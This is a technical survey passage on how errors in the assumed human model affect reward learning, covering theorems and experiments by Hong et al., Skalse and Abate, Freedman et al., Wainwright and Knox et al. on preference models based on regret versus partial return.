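These results probably overstate what a model of biases is worth in practice. Log loss penalizes a learner for confusing two rewards even when the same behaviour is best under both. The Boltzmann model also had a fixed β of 10, which assumes people are quite reliable. A lower β would have made the learner less confident in its wrong conclusions, with almost no downside.

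### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues asked how accurate a human model has to be. Their learner uses maximum likelihood, so it picks the reward under which its human model makes the observed actions most probable. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. The divergence is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the log of the ratio of the person's probability to the model's. It is zero when the two agree.

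Their first theorem is discouraging. It applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. Take any human model, any set of observed actions and any small number ε. There is then a possible person with these properties:

- The person's KL divergence from the model is below ε in every state and for every reward.
- Each observed action is the one this person was most likely to take.
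- The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

If the range of candidate rewards is wide, the error is therefore huge, however small ε is.

The proof constructs this person from the data. It starts with the learner's own human model and a reward far from the one the learner will infer. For that reward only, it raises the probability of a tiny interval around each observed action. The intervals can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but every action in the data falls inside one.

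For example, suppose people choose a number between 0 and 1. When θ is close to 0 they prefer low numbers, and when it is close to 1 they prefer high ones. One person has a θ close to 0 but also an unusual preference for a narrow range of numbers near 1. If the learner sees only one choice from that person, and the choice falls in that range, the learner will infer that θ is close to 1.

The theorem is a weak reason to worry about real people, because its proof depends on choosing the person after seeing the data. The sliver is so narrow that the person would almost never pick from it, and a fresh set of choices would very probably correct the mistake. But the theorem shows that a small KL divergence cannot by itself guarantee a small reward error.

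### When a better model has to help

Hong and colleagues then proved a more hopeful result. If θ\* is the true reward, θ̃ the inferred one, π\* the person's behaviour and π̃ the learner's model of it, then under certain assumptions

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

where the expectation on the right is over the states that the person visits. The bound is linear in the squared error, so a human model with a quarter of the KL divergence halves the distance that the bound allows.

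The most important assumption is strong log-concavity, which means that the log of the probability of an action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least the constant c. The function can then have only one peak and must fall away from it reasonably fast.

Hong and colleagues assume this of both the person and the learner's human model. With unlimited data, however, only the learner's model has to satisfy it. Let ℓ(θ) be the average of −log π̃ over the person's actions, which is the quantity that the learner minimises. Because ℓ curves upwards by at least c and is lowest at θ̃,

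(c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ ℓ(θ\*) − ℓ(θ̃)

ℓ(θ\*) equals the entropy of the person's behaviour plus the KL divergence, and ℓ(θ̃) can't be lower than that entropy, since no model predicts behaviour better than the true probabilities do. The right-hand side is therefore at most the KL divergence, which gives the bound. This argument holds however irregular the person is. Limited data adds estimation error.

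So whether the usual human models are log-concave matters more than whether real people are. For a single choice between two options with a reward gap of θ, and β = 1, the Boltzmann model is log-concave with curvature P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first option. The curvature is 0.25 at θ = 0, about 0.045 at θ = 3 and about 0.00005 at θ = 10. If θ can be anywhere from −10 to 10, 2/c is about 44,000. The squared error can't exceed 400 on that range, so the bound is useless unless the KL divergence is below about 0.009.

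The assumption can fail when people plan ahead. Suppose a street to the left leads first to a park and eventually to an excellent coffee house, and a street to the right leads to an ordinary café. Someone who doesn't care for coffee turns left for the park, someone who likes it a little turns right, and someone who loves it turns left for the coffee house. The probability of turning left therefore has two peaks as the value of coffee rises. Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample on a grid of nine squares, and such cases are probably common wherever the same first step leads to several goals. The assumption also fails whenever two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour.

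Their experiments gave better results than this might suggest. In three gridworlds, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer where the player wanted to land. Some simulated players misjudged the thrusters' power, and others had not finished learning the game. In each case, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, without sudden jumps.

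For the test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true person. They then gave the learner a series of human models, each mixing a near-optimal player with this network. The reward error fell as the network's share of the mixture grew.

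This was an easier test than a researcher would face in practice, because each new model moved straight towards the truth. A researcher who adds hyperbolic discounting to a human model corrects one error and leaves the others, and if that error had been cancelling out another, the inferred reward could get worse. The learner also had only one unknown number to infer, within a known range, in both the gridworlds and Lunar Lander.

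### Flexible rewards make small errors worse

The outlook is worse when the reward can be any function of the person's moves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They object to the ordinary distance, which Hong and colleagues used, because it puts a very small reward close to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

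If the learner is even slightly wrong about how steeply the person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions lead to, there is provably no guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one will be below 0.5. At that distance, the two rewards are almost unrelated.

Many different rewards produce the same behaviour. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ never changes which policy is best, because the additions cancel along any path. If the person's γ is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98, the additions no longer cancel exactly, and each move leaves an error of 0.01·Φ(s′). Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the error can be too.

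This is a worst case over every conceivable reward, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid it. The experiments by Hong and colleagues used a single bounded parameter, which ruled out a large Φ and may be why small errors in the human model were harmless. A neural network trained as a reward model is much more flexible.

More recent work also finds that the harm from a wrong model depends on the kind of mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who judge a state by what it will lead to, and a learner that takes their judgments as a measure of how good the state is in itself. Even with unlimited data, the learned reward is the state's long-run value plus a constant. In the paper's main example, one state is unpleasant, with a reward of −1, but leads to a very good one. The best policy passes through the unpleasant state,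 but a policy trained on the learned reward stays there and earns −1 at every step.

Preferences can also form a cycle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle because it gives each answer a single score. People favour {a, b} over {c, d} when their preferences between the two pairs are averaged as log-odds, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives {c, d} the higher average score, even with unlimited data. The example is fragile, since the lead of {a, b} depends on one lopsided comparison. If win rates are averaged instead of log-odds, {a, b} wins slightly under half the time.

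Two results from 2026 are more reassuring. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if some reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual estimation error. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* considers the case where people's comparisons depart from the assumed model by a limited total amount over training. Its upper and lower bounds on the reward lost grow in the same way with that total. Small departures therefore cause a limited loss of reward in that setting, but no algorithm can avoid the loss entirely.

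### Options the person never considered

A learner can correctly model how people choose but still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper, larger packet beside it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

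They simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava, and gave the learner a wrong list of the routes each person could have shown. The table gives the average reward lost compared with a learner that had the right list. "Best route" means the best on either list.

| Learner's list of routes | Could the person have shown the best route? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
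| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the wrong list usually did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the largest of which was 24.7.

In those disasters, the learner updated towards the opposite of the true reward. Suppose a person can show only two bad routes and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. The learner's list leaves out the worse route and adds several better ones. The person's choice is now the longest route on the list and crosses the most lava, so the learner infers that the person likes long walks through lava. This can't happen if the learner's list includes everything the person could have done, because it then still includes the options the person rejected.

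Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list of options. This reduces the risk of a disaster, though the peanut example shows that a list can also be too long. A longer list makes exact inference harder. When people compare two answers from a language model, the learner is given both options, so a wrong list is mainly a problem for demonstrations and corrections.

In a fifth grid, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route, as a real person plausibly might, and considered only routes that finished there, all of which crossed lava. The learner wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The resulting policy lost 0.666.

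### Fitting a single number

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* compares a default value of the reliability parameter, β = 1, with a fitted value. To fit β, the experimenter tells a person what to want, observes the person's choices, and finds the value that makes those choices most probable. The simulations used four known rewards with five pieces of feedback each. The fitted values were off by about 0.05 on average, so fitting β adds very little inference error.

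Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Under the true reward, the probability that a person picks an option worse than the best one by Δ is at most exp(−βΔ). For Δ = 2, this bound is 0.14 when β = 1 but 0.00005 when β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 will therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one such mistake, whereas a learner whose β is too low only draws weaker conclusions than it could.

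A wrong β is harmless when the learner can compensate by rescaling the reward. Skalse and Abate confirm this for a learner that sees the person's full policy. In these simulations, the learner had only five pieces of feedback and could not rescale the reward, because all candidate rewards had the same overall size.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. One simulated person was both myopic and inclined to judge an experience by its most intense moment. On a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a random one, the loss was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. Fitting this one number therefore achieved about 80% of the improvement that the exact model did. The exact model's further gain of 0.06 is less than the standard error of these results, and a modest amount of inference error would cancel it.

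For optimistic and pessimistic people, however, a fitted β did no better than the default, and the loss grew as the bias became stronger. The best-fitting β varied with the reward, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over to new ones. For some strong biases of this kind, no combination of β and reward came close to the person's behaviour. A proper model of the bias has the most potential to help with people like this.

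A study with seven people gave similar results. They steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from their steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway.

The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Setting β too low can also hurt performance then. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons and poor at demonstrations, and a system that assumed β = 1 for both tended to ask for the wrong kind.

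Calibration is the main practical difficulty because people have to pursue an assigned goal as though it were their own. The paper notes that a system could instead estimate β from ordinary behaviour by averaging over the possible rewards, but it does not test this.

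## When a wrong model suits an approximate method

A myopic person's mistakes are not random, so a fitted β does not describe the person correctly, but it can still reduce the loss. A parameter can similarly compensate for errors in the inference method. If the method has to be approximate, the true parameters may not be the best ones to use.

Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model*, proved that when predictions are computed approximately, a fitting method that converges to the wrong parameters even with unlimited data can lead to better predictions than the true parameters would. The proof covers a family of statistical models common in image processing and does not address human wants. But it is the strongest theoretical reason to expect that a more accurate human model could make a system worse, even if building and fitting the model took no effort.

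### A commuter and a distorted predictor

Suppose a commuter chooses between the train and the car as the Bradley–Terry model describes. The train is worth one unit more than the car, so the commuter takes it on 73% of days. Every ten minutes of delay lowers the train's value by half a unit. The software that predicts these choices wrongly multiplies every difference in value by 1.5 before converting it into a probability.

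Given the true gap of 1, the software predicts 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, for a day without delays. An engineer who adjusts the gap until the predictions match the commuter's record on such days will get 2/3, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. This value is wrong and more data will not correct it, but the software correctly predicts 73% when it uses it.

The software also exaggerates the effect of a delay, so the wrong gap does not work equally well every day:

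| Delay | Actual chance of taking the train | Prediction with a gap of 2/3 | Prediction with the true gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| 5 minutes | 68% | 65% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 62% | 56% | 68% |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 38% | 50% |

The wrong gap gives better predictions for short delays, and the two are about equally good at ten minutes. At twenty minutes the train and the car are worth the same to the commuter, so the true gap gives exactly the right answer, since 1.5 times zero is zero.

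### Why exact probabilities are out of reach

Wainwright studied Markov random fields, which describe many quantities that each depend directly on only a few neighbours. In a black-and-white picture, for example, adjacent pixels usually match. Let x_s be +1 if pixel s is white and −1 if it is black. The model gives a whole picture x the probability

p(x; θ) = exp( Σ θ_s·x_s + Σ θ_st·x_s·x_t − A(θ) )

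The first sum runs over pixels and the second over pairs of neighbours. The parameter θ_s biases a pixel towards white or black, θ_st sets how strongly two neighbours tend to match, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one.

To clean up a noisy picture, a program computes the marginal probability of each pixel, the chance that the pixel was white given the whole noisy picture. The direct calculation adds up the probabilities of all possible pictures in which that pixel is white. Even at 8 by 8 pixels, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pictures, or about 18 billion billion. Faster exact methods can handle a picture this small, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the width of the grid.

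The exact marginals also solve an optimisation problem. Of all the sets of marginals μ that some distribution over pictures could produce, they maximise

θ·μ + H(μ)

where H(μ) is the entropy, or randomness, of the most random distribution with those marginals. This problem is no easier to solve exactly, because the constraints that define the possible marginals are too numerous to list and H has no explicit formula when the network of neighbours contains loops. The approximate method replaces both:

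- It keeps only the constraint that pairs must agree about any pixel they share. Some impossible combinations satisfy this constraint. For instance, it allows three pixels that all differ from one another, although with two colours at least two of them must match.
- It replaces the entropy with one averaged over loop-free parts of the network, for which an exact formula exists.

The new problem is a convex relaxation, meaning it has looser constraints and a single best solution. An algorithm called tree-reweighted belief propagation can find that solution efficiently, but its marginals usually have some approximation error.

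### How the two errors cancel

Write μ(θ) for the exact marginals and τ(θ) for the approximate ones. Let θ\* be the true parameters and θ̂ the ones that a program gets by fitting through the relaxation with unlimited data. The argument has five steps:

1. Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for parameters whose marginals match the frequencies in the data. With exact inference it would find θ\*.
2. Fitting through the relaxation makes the approximate marginals match the same frequencies, so τ(θ̂) = μ(θ\*). Since τ and μ are different functions, θ̂ generally differs from θ\*.
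3. If a new picture is pure noise, the best prediction is simply μ(θ\*). The approximate method gives exactly this answer when it uses θ̂. When it uses θ\*, it gives τ(θ\*), which is usually wrong.
4. A more informative picture adds some vector γ to the parameters, much as a delay changes the value of the train. The error in the marginals is then

   τ(θ̂ + γ) − μ(θ\* + γ) = [τ(θ̂ + γ) − τ(θ̂)] − [μ(θ\* + γ) − μ(θ\*)]

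   because τ(θ̂) and μ(θ\*) are equal and cancel.
5. Each bracket measures how far one set of marginals moves in response to γ. Both functions are Lipschitz, which means that their output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their input. The size of the error is therefore at most L‖γ‖ for some constant L, and it is small whenever the new picture contains little information.

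The exact marginals always have the Lipschitz property. Wainwright proves that the approximate ones have it too if the function that replaces the entropy has at least some fixed amount of downward curvature everywhere. Without this property, the two sets of marginals could be equal for one input and far apart for a slightly different one.

At the other extreme, when the new picture has almost no noise, the best prediction is close to the picture itself and errors in the marginals hardly matter. The proof therefore guarantees good predictions for very noisy and very clean pictures. In between, the bound is loose, and it does not imply that θ̂ does better than θ\*.

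### How much the wrong parameters help

Wainwright tested this on an 8 by 8 grid, small enough to allow comparison with the best possible predictor. Each point had a hidden label that determined which of two bell curves its value came from. The program received α times the value plus √(1 − α²) times random noise, and used the approximate method with each set of parameters to recover the value.

The wrong parameters gave a lower mean squared error until α reached about 0.40, above which the true parameters did slightly better. At α = 0.40 the noise has more than twice the weight of the signal, so the wrong parameters helped only when the data was very noisy. The choice of parameters also made little difference, since neither set raised the error more than about 7% above the optimum.

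Using the same approximation for fitting and prediction doesn't guarantee good predictions. Wainwright also tried ordinary belief propagation, an older, non-convex method, using it for both fitting and prediction. It did slightly better than the tree-reweighted method when neighbours had little influence on each other. But when their influence was strong, its error was up to 50% above the optimum, and sometimes higher than if the program had ignored the neighbours altogether.

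In some cases no parameters can compensate for the approximation's errors. *Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities* (Pitkow, Ahmadian and Miller, 2011) shows that ordinary belief propagation cannot produce the marginals of many distributions with any parameters, and that fitting can make its answers worse. *What Cannot be Learned with Bethe Approximations* (2012) proves that the matching in step 2 can fail for this method because the approximation behind it is not convex.

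*Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference* (Domke, 2013) uses photographs to compare ways of fitting the parameters. One task was to remove artificial noise from black-and-white versions, and another was to mark which pixels belonged to a horse. The table shows the percentage of pixels that each program got wrong on new pictures. The programs in the first three rows all predict with the tree-reweighted method.

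| How the parameters were fitted | Heavy noise | Light noise | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudolikelihood | 20.4 | 3.0 | 24.9 |
| Through the relaxation | 14.3 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Directly for accurate predictions | 12.6 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| Ignoring neighbours | 42.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 |

Pseudolikelihood fits the probability of each pixel given the true values of all the others, so it needs no approximate marginals. Under suitable conditions it converges to the true parameters, but it did worst of the three on both of the harder tasks. On the horses it did much worse than ignoring neighbours. Direct fitting runs the approximate method during training and adjusts the parameters to make that method's predictions as accurate as possible. It reduced the error of even a cruder approximation, mean field, from 20.0% to 10.6% on the horses.

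These results support fitting parameters to the method that will use them, but they are not a clean test of Wainwright's theory. Real photographs do not come from a Markov random field, so pseudolikelihood has no true parameters to estimate. Domke attributes the differences under heavy noise to the model being wrong, and found in a separate simulation that direct fitting gives better results when the model is wrong, even with exact inference.

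### Replacing one half of a matched pair

Suppose someone repairs the commuter software so that it no longer multiplies by 1.5, but keeps the fitted gap of 2/3. Its prediction for a day without delays falls from a correct 73% to 66%. If they instead correct the gap but keep the multiplication, the prediction rises to 82%. Either correction improves one component but, without the other, makes the prediction less accurate.

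*When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott et al., 2020) found the same effect in neural networks. The networks it studied learn how quickly a set of numbers should change, and a separate numerical solver calculates the changes step by step. Networks trained with large, inaccurate steps classified images about as well as those trained with small ones, but their classification accuracy dropped sharply when they were then run with a more accurate solver. The drop disappeared for networks trained with steps below a critical size, which varied between datasets. So when the approximate method is already accurate enough during training, the parameters have little error to compensate for, and an engineer can safely switch to a more accurate method.

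The same thing could easily happen in reward learning. A team that has tuned its training settings around Boltzmann rationality might switch to a better human model, keep the old settings and see worse results. Those results would not show that the new model describes people less well.

Refitting everything that depends on a changed component does not always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe experiments with a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. Improving one model sometimes made the whole system worse, even after they had retrained the models that used its output. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) gives a similar warning about systems that write image captions. A team therefore has to retest the components together.

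### Good predictions from a false preference

A compensating parameter misdescribes the person. A fitted gap of 2/3 implies that the commuter would start to prefer the car after a delay of about 13 minutes, when the true figure is 20. A journey planner that relied on this gap would recommend the car too early, even though the gap predicts the commuter's choices perfectly on days without delays.

Developers of language models can use this kind of compensation deliberately. Many systems generate several answers and show the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) proves that for any fixed procedure like this, ordinary training on a suitably transformed reward produces the best policy for that procedure. If the system keeps only the best answer, for example, a policy that is occasionally excellent may be better than one that is always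 decent. The paper's practical method raised the rate at which final answers beat the original model's by 3–8% compared with other training methods. The right transformation depends on the procedure, so it adds no information about what people value.

Wainwright's result is likewise about prediction, where wrong parameters do no harm as long as the predictions are good. In reward learning, we often need the reward itself, so that another planner can pursue it in another environment. Shah and colleagues inferred rewards through an imperfect network but scored them with an exact planner, so any adjustment that compensated for the network's flaws counted as an error. This may account for some of the ten points they lost. The rewards were fitted to make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, so planning with the same network might have scored better in the original grids, but a system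 that can only reproduce that behaviour has not learned what the person wants.

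## Explaining preferences by regret instead of reward

Many systems learn a reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. People watch two short clips of a robot or a game character and pick the better one. Their choices are usually modelled by applying Bradley–Terry to whole clips, which assumes that people tend to pick the clip that collected more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge how far each clip fell short of the best available behaviour. This model fits people's answers better, but a learner using it has to know the best behaviour, which depends on the reward it is still trying to learn.

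### Two ways to compare the same clips

Call a clip a segment, σ, made up of states and the actions taken in them. Its partial return is the sum of the rewards collected in it. The partial-return model is

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic( partial return of σ₁ − partial return of σ₂ )

The regret model needs two more quantities. V\*(s) is the total future reward that the best policy would collect from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The difference is what the action gives up, and a segment's regret is the sum of these differences over its actions:

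regret(σ) = Σ [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic( regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) )

If chance plays no part in what happens, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret(σ) = V\*(start) − [ partial return + V\*(end) ]

Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 for every move and starts five moves from its destination, so V\*(start) is −5. In the first clip it drives two moves towards the destination, and in the second it drives two moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip ends three moves from the destination, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

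The two models also differ in how they treat luck. A clip of somebody buying a lottery ticket and winning scores well on partial return but poorly on regret, which counts the purchase as a mistake. The models give the same preference when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of a task that involves no chance, because no future value is left after the clips end.

### What each kind of preference can reveal

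Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based preferences identify the best policies, given unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments. A segment's regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. The preferences therefore rank all optimal segments equal first, and those segments show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof holds with or without noise in the answers. However, the preferences are only shown to identify the best policies for one environment, not the exact reward.

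Preferences based on partial return can fail to identify the best policies in three situations:

- **Tasks that can end early or late.** Add 2 to the reward for every move and the van earns 1 per move instead of paying 1, so its best plan is never to arrive. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences do not change.
- **Answers without noise.** Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative is a safe 0. People who compare partial returns will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then be a bad one. Under the regret model, they prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, and the reverse when it is 9.
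- **Segments with a single action.** These comparisons contain no information about how much a person discounts later rewards.

These results concern how informative each kind of preference would be if people had it. Whether people do compare regret is an empirical question.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van crosses a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts and practised driving. The researchers therefore knew the true reward but hid it from the learning algorithm.

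Of 143 participants, 58 were dropped because they did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 because they preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one at least once. The other 50 gave 1,812 preferences between segments of up to three moves.

The researchers scored each human model by its average log loss on answers it had not been fitted to. Guessing scores 0.693, while partial return scored 0.620 and regret scored 0.573. Regret improved on guessing by 0.120, compared with 0.073 for partial return. The gap between the two models would probably be smaller for ordinary comparisons, because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the models disagreed.

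The regret model does not fully describe how people decide either. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start value, the partial return and the end value, reduced the loss to 0.548. People gave the end value almost as much weight as the partial return, as the regret model requires, but they gave the start value only about half as much.

The two models differed far more in the rewards they learned than in how well they fit the preferences. Knox and colleagues planned with each learned reward and scored the resulting policy on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. With rewards learned from an initial batch of 1,437 preferences, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7.

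Most of that failure came from the initial data rather than from psychology. The first batch contained no pairs in which one trip ended sooner than the other, so a learner using partial return could not determine whether an extra move was good or bad. After the researchers added such pairs and some others, both models reached at least 0.9 whenever they had about 180 preferences or more. Removing only the pairs with early endings brought the score back to −12.7. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model still reached 0.9 more often.

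A team that prefers partial return can therefore avoid the worst failure just by choosing its comparisons well. This assumes that people don't care what happens after the task ends, but someone who thinks the van could then make another delivery might care.

### Values that change as the reward is learned

To compute regret, the learner needs V\* and Q\* for its current guess at the reward, and both change whenever the guess does. Exact inference would therefore mean solving the whole planning problem again after each adjustment, and Knox and colleagues made 5,000 passes through the data.

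They avoided this with successor features, a way of storing what a policy does so that any reward can be applied to it later. It works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as moves on brick, coins and sheep:

1. Generate random rewards and find the best policy for each. On the delivery grid this produced 70 rewards with distinct policies.
2. For each policy and each state, record how much of every feature the policy would go on to encounter. These totals are the successor features.
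3. To value a policy under a new guess at the reward, multiply the totals by the new weights. This needs no further planning.
4. Estimate V\* as the value of the best policy in the collection, and estimate Q\* in the same way. Knox and colleagues used a smooth version of the maximum so that they could train by gradient descent.

The true V\* can be higher than this estimate, because the best policy may be missing from the collection, but it can never be lower. If none of the stored policies uses a certain shortcut, a clip of the van entering it looks like a mistake, because every stored policy would turn round and come out again. If people prefer that clip, the learner has to change the reward to fit their preference.

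The approximation also made training slower and less stable. The loss fell, jumped and fell again, so the researchers kept the reward from the best point in training instead of the end. They expect choosing a good collection of policies to be difficult in complex environments.

Neither this study nor the later experiments that reused its algorithm replaced the successor-feature approximation with exact regret during learning and compared the results, though this should have been feasible on a 10 by 10 grid. The error from successor features alone is therefore unknown.

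The simulations limit how large the inference error could have been. Knox and colleagues generated preferences from exact regret in 100 random grids, then learned from them with the approximation. The human model was correct by construction, so any shortfall was inference error. The learned reward scored at least 0.9 in 96 of the grids with 3,000 preferences and in 83 with 30, which suggests that scarce data caused more of the inference error than the approximation did. On the human data, a score of 0.999 means that model error and inference error were both very small, unless they cancelled out.

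The regret model clearly met the break-even condition on the delivery task, at least for the first batch of preferences. But the task had only six reward features, all known in advance, and a planner could solve it exactly. For a robot or a language model, there is no such short, known list of features, and a planner can't solve the task exactly.

### Learning the policy without a reward

An action's regret is the negative of its optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). The regret model depends on the reward only through A\*, so a learner could skip learning the reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues do this in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) by training a policy directly on the comparisons.

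They change the definition of the best policy slightly, by giving it a bonus of size α for keeping its actions varied. The best policy π\* then chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α). Taking logarithms gives

A\*(s, a) = α · log π\*(a | s)

Ignoring discounting, the regret model becomes

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic( α·Σ log π(a | s) over σ₁ − α·Σ log π(a | s) over σ₂ )

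For example, suppose α is 1, and the policy gives each of the two actions in one clip a probability of 0.8 and each of the two in the other a probability of 0.1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01), or 98%. Training adjusts the policy to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. As *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) explains, this replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning that would normally follow it.

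The method never has to re-estimate V\*, but it loses some advantages of learning a reward. A planner can work out the long-run consequences of a simple reward in every state. Without a planner, the policy has to learn those consequences from the comparisons, and it will probably need more comparisons when the reward is simple and the behaviour is complicated. The policy is also specific to one environment. If the roads change, there is no reward to use for planning a new route.

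*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) raises the separate problem that the method ignores which policy produced each clip. When chance affects the outcome, the learner may mistake the result of a poor policy for bad luck. The paper's remedy is to label each clip with the policy that produced it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this confusion does not arise in the deterministic setting it studies, and argues that regret is still a good model of human judgment there.

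### Mistaking advantage for reward

Another way to avoid this difficulty is to keep assuming partial return and accept that it is wrong. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, learning from regret-based answers with the partial-return model worked better than learning from partial-return answers with the regret model. A follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, explains why this mistake often does little harm.

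A learner that assumes partial return assigns a number to each action so that the totals explain which clips people prefer. If people compare regret instead, the numbers that fit are the optimal advantages. The learner then gives these to a planner as though they were rewards. In the van example, each move towards the destination gets 0 and each move away gets −2. A planner that maximises the total still sends the van straight there.

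This holds generally if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative advantages, so the highest possible total is 0, and only optimal actions achieve it. Policies that maximize this total are therefore optimal, even though the human model is wrong.

Using the advantage in place of the true reward can even make learning easier, because the advantage shows at once whether a move was good, while the true reward may not show it until much later. In 100 simulated environments, a standard trial-and-error algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

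Estimated advantages can still cause problems when a planner treats them as rewards in a task that can end at different times. Adding a constant to all of them doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons, so the best action's estimate may be above or below 0. If the estimates around some loop add up to more than 0, the planner does best by repeating that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the planner tries to finish, even in a task where it should keep going.

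Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. They compared planning with the advantages as rewards with taking the action that has the highest advantage, a choice that doesn't change if a constant is added to every advantage. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue with zero reward after the task ends moved the best values closer to 0 but did not fully correct them.

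The same analysis reinterprets how developers train chatbots. They typically train for the highest score on each answer, as though the rest of the conversation did not matter. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If it is an advantage, it already accounts for the later conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, so here the regret model adds no inference error and changes no behaviour. The choice of interpretation would matter if developers added up scores over a whole conversation.

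### Changing people's answers to fit the model

A developer can also reduce human-model error by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of moving people towards partial return or regret, mostly on the delivery task:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. The groups had 39 and 43 people, with 42 controls. This requires knowing the reward, so it only shows that influence is possible.
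- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with practice and feedback. Each group had 10 people. In a follow-up, new groups had the same training and then judged clips from a different game.
- They changed only the question. Controls saw "Which path do you prefer?" The others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had 9 people.

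The table shows the percentage of answers that a noise-free version of each human model predicted correctly.

| Method | Partial return, controls | Partial return, influenced | Regret, controls | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, different game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
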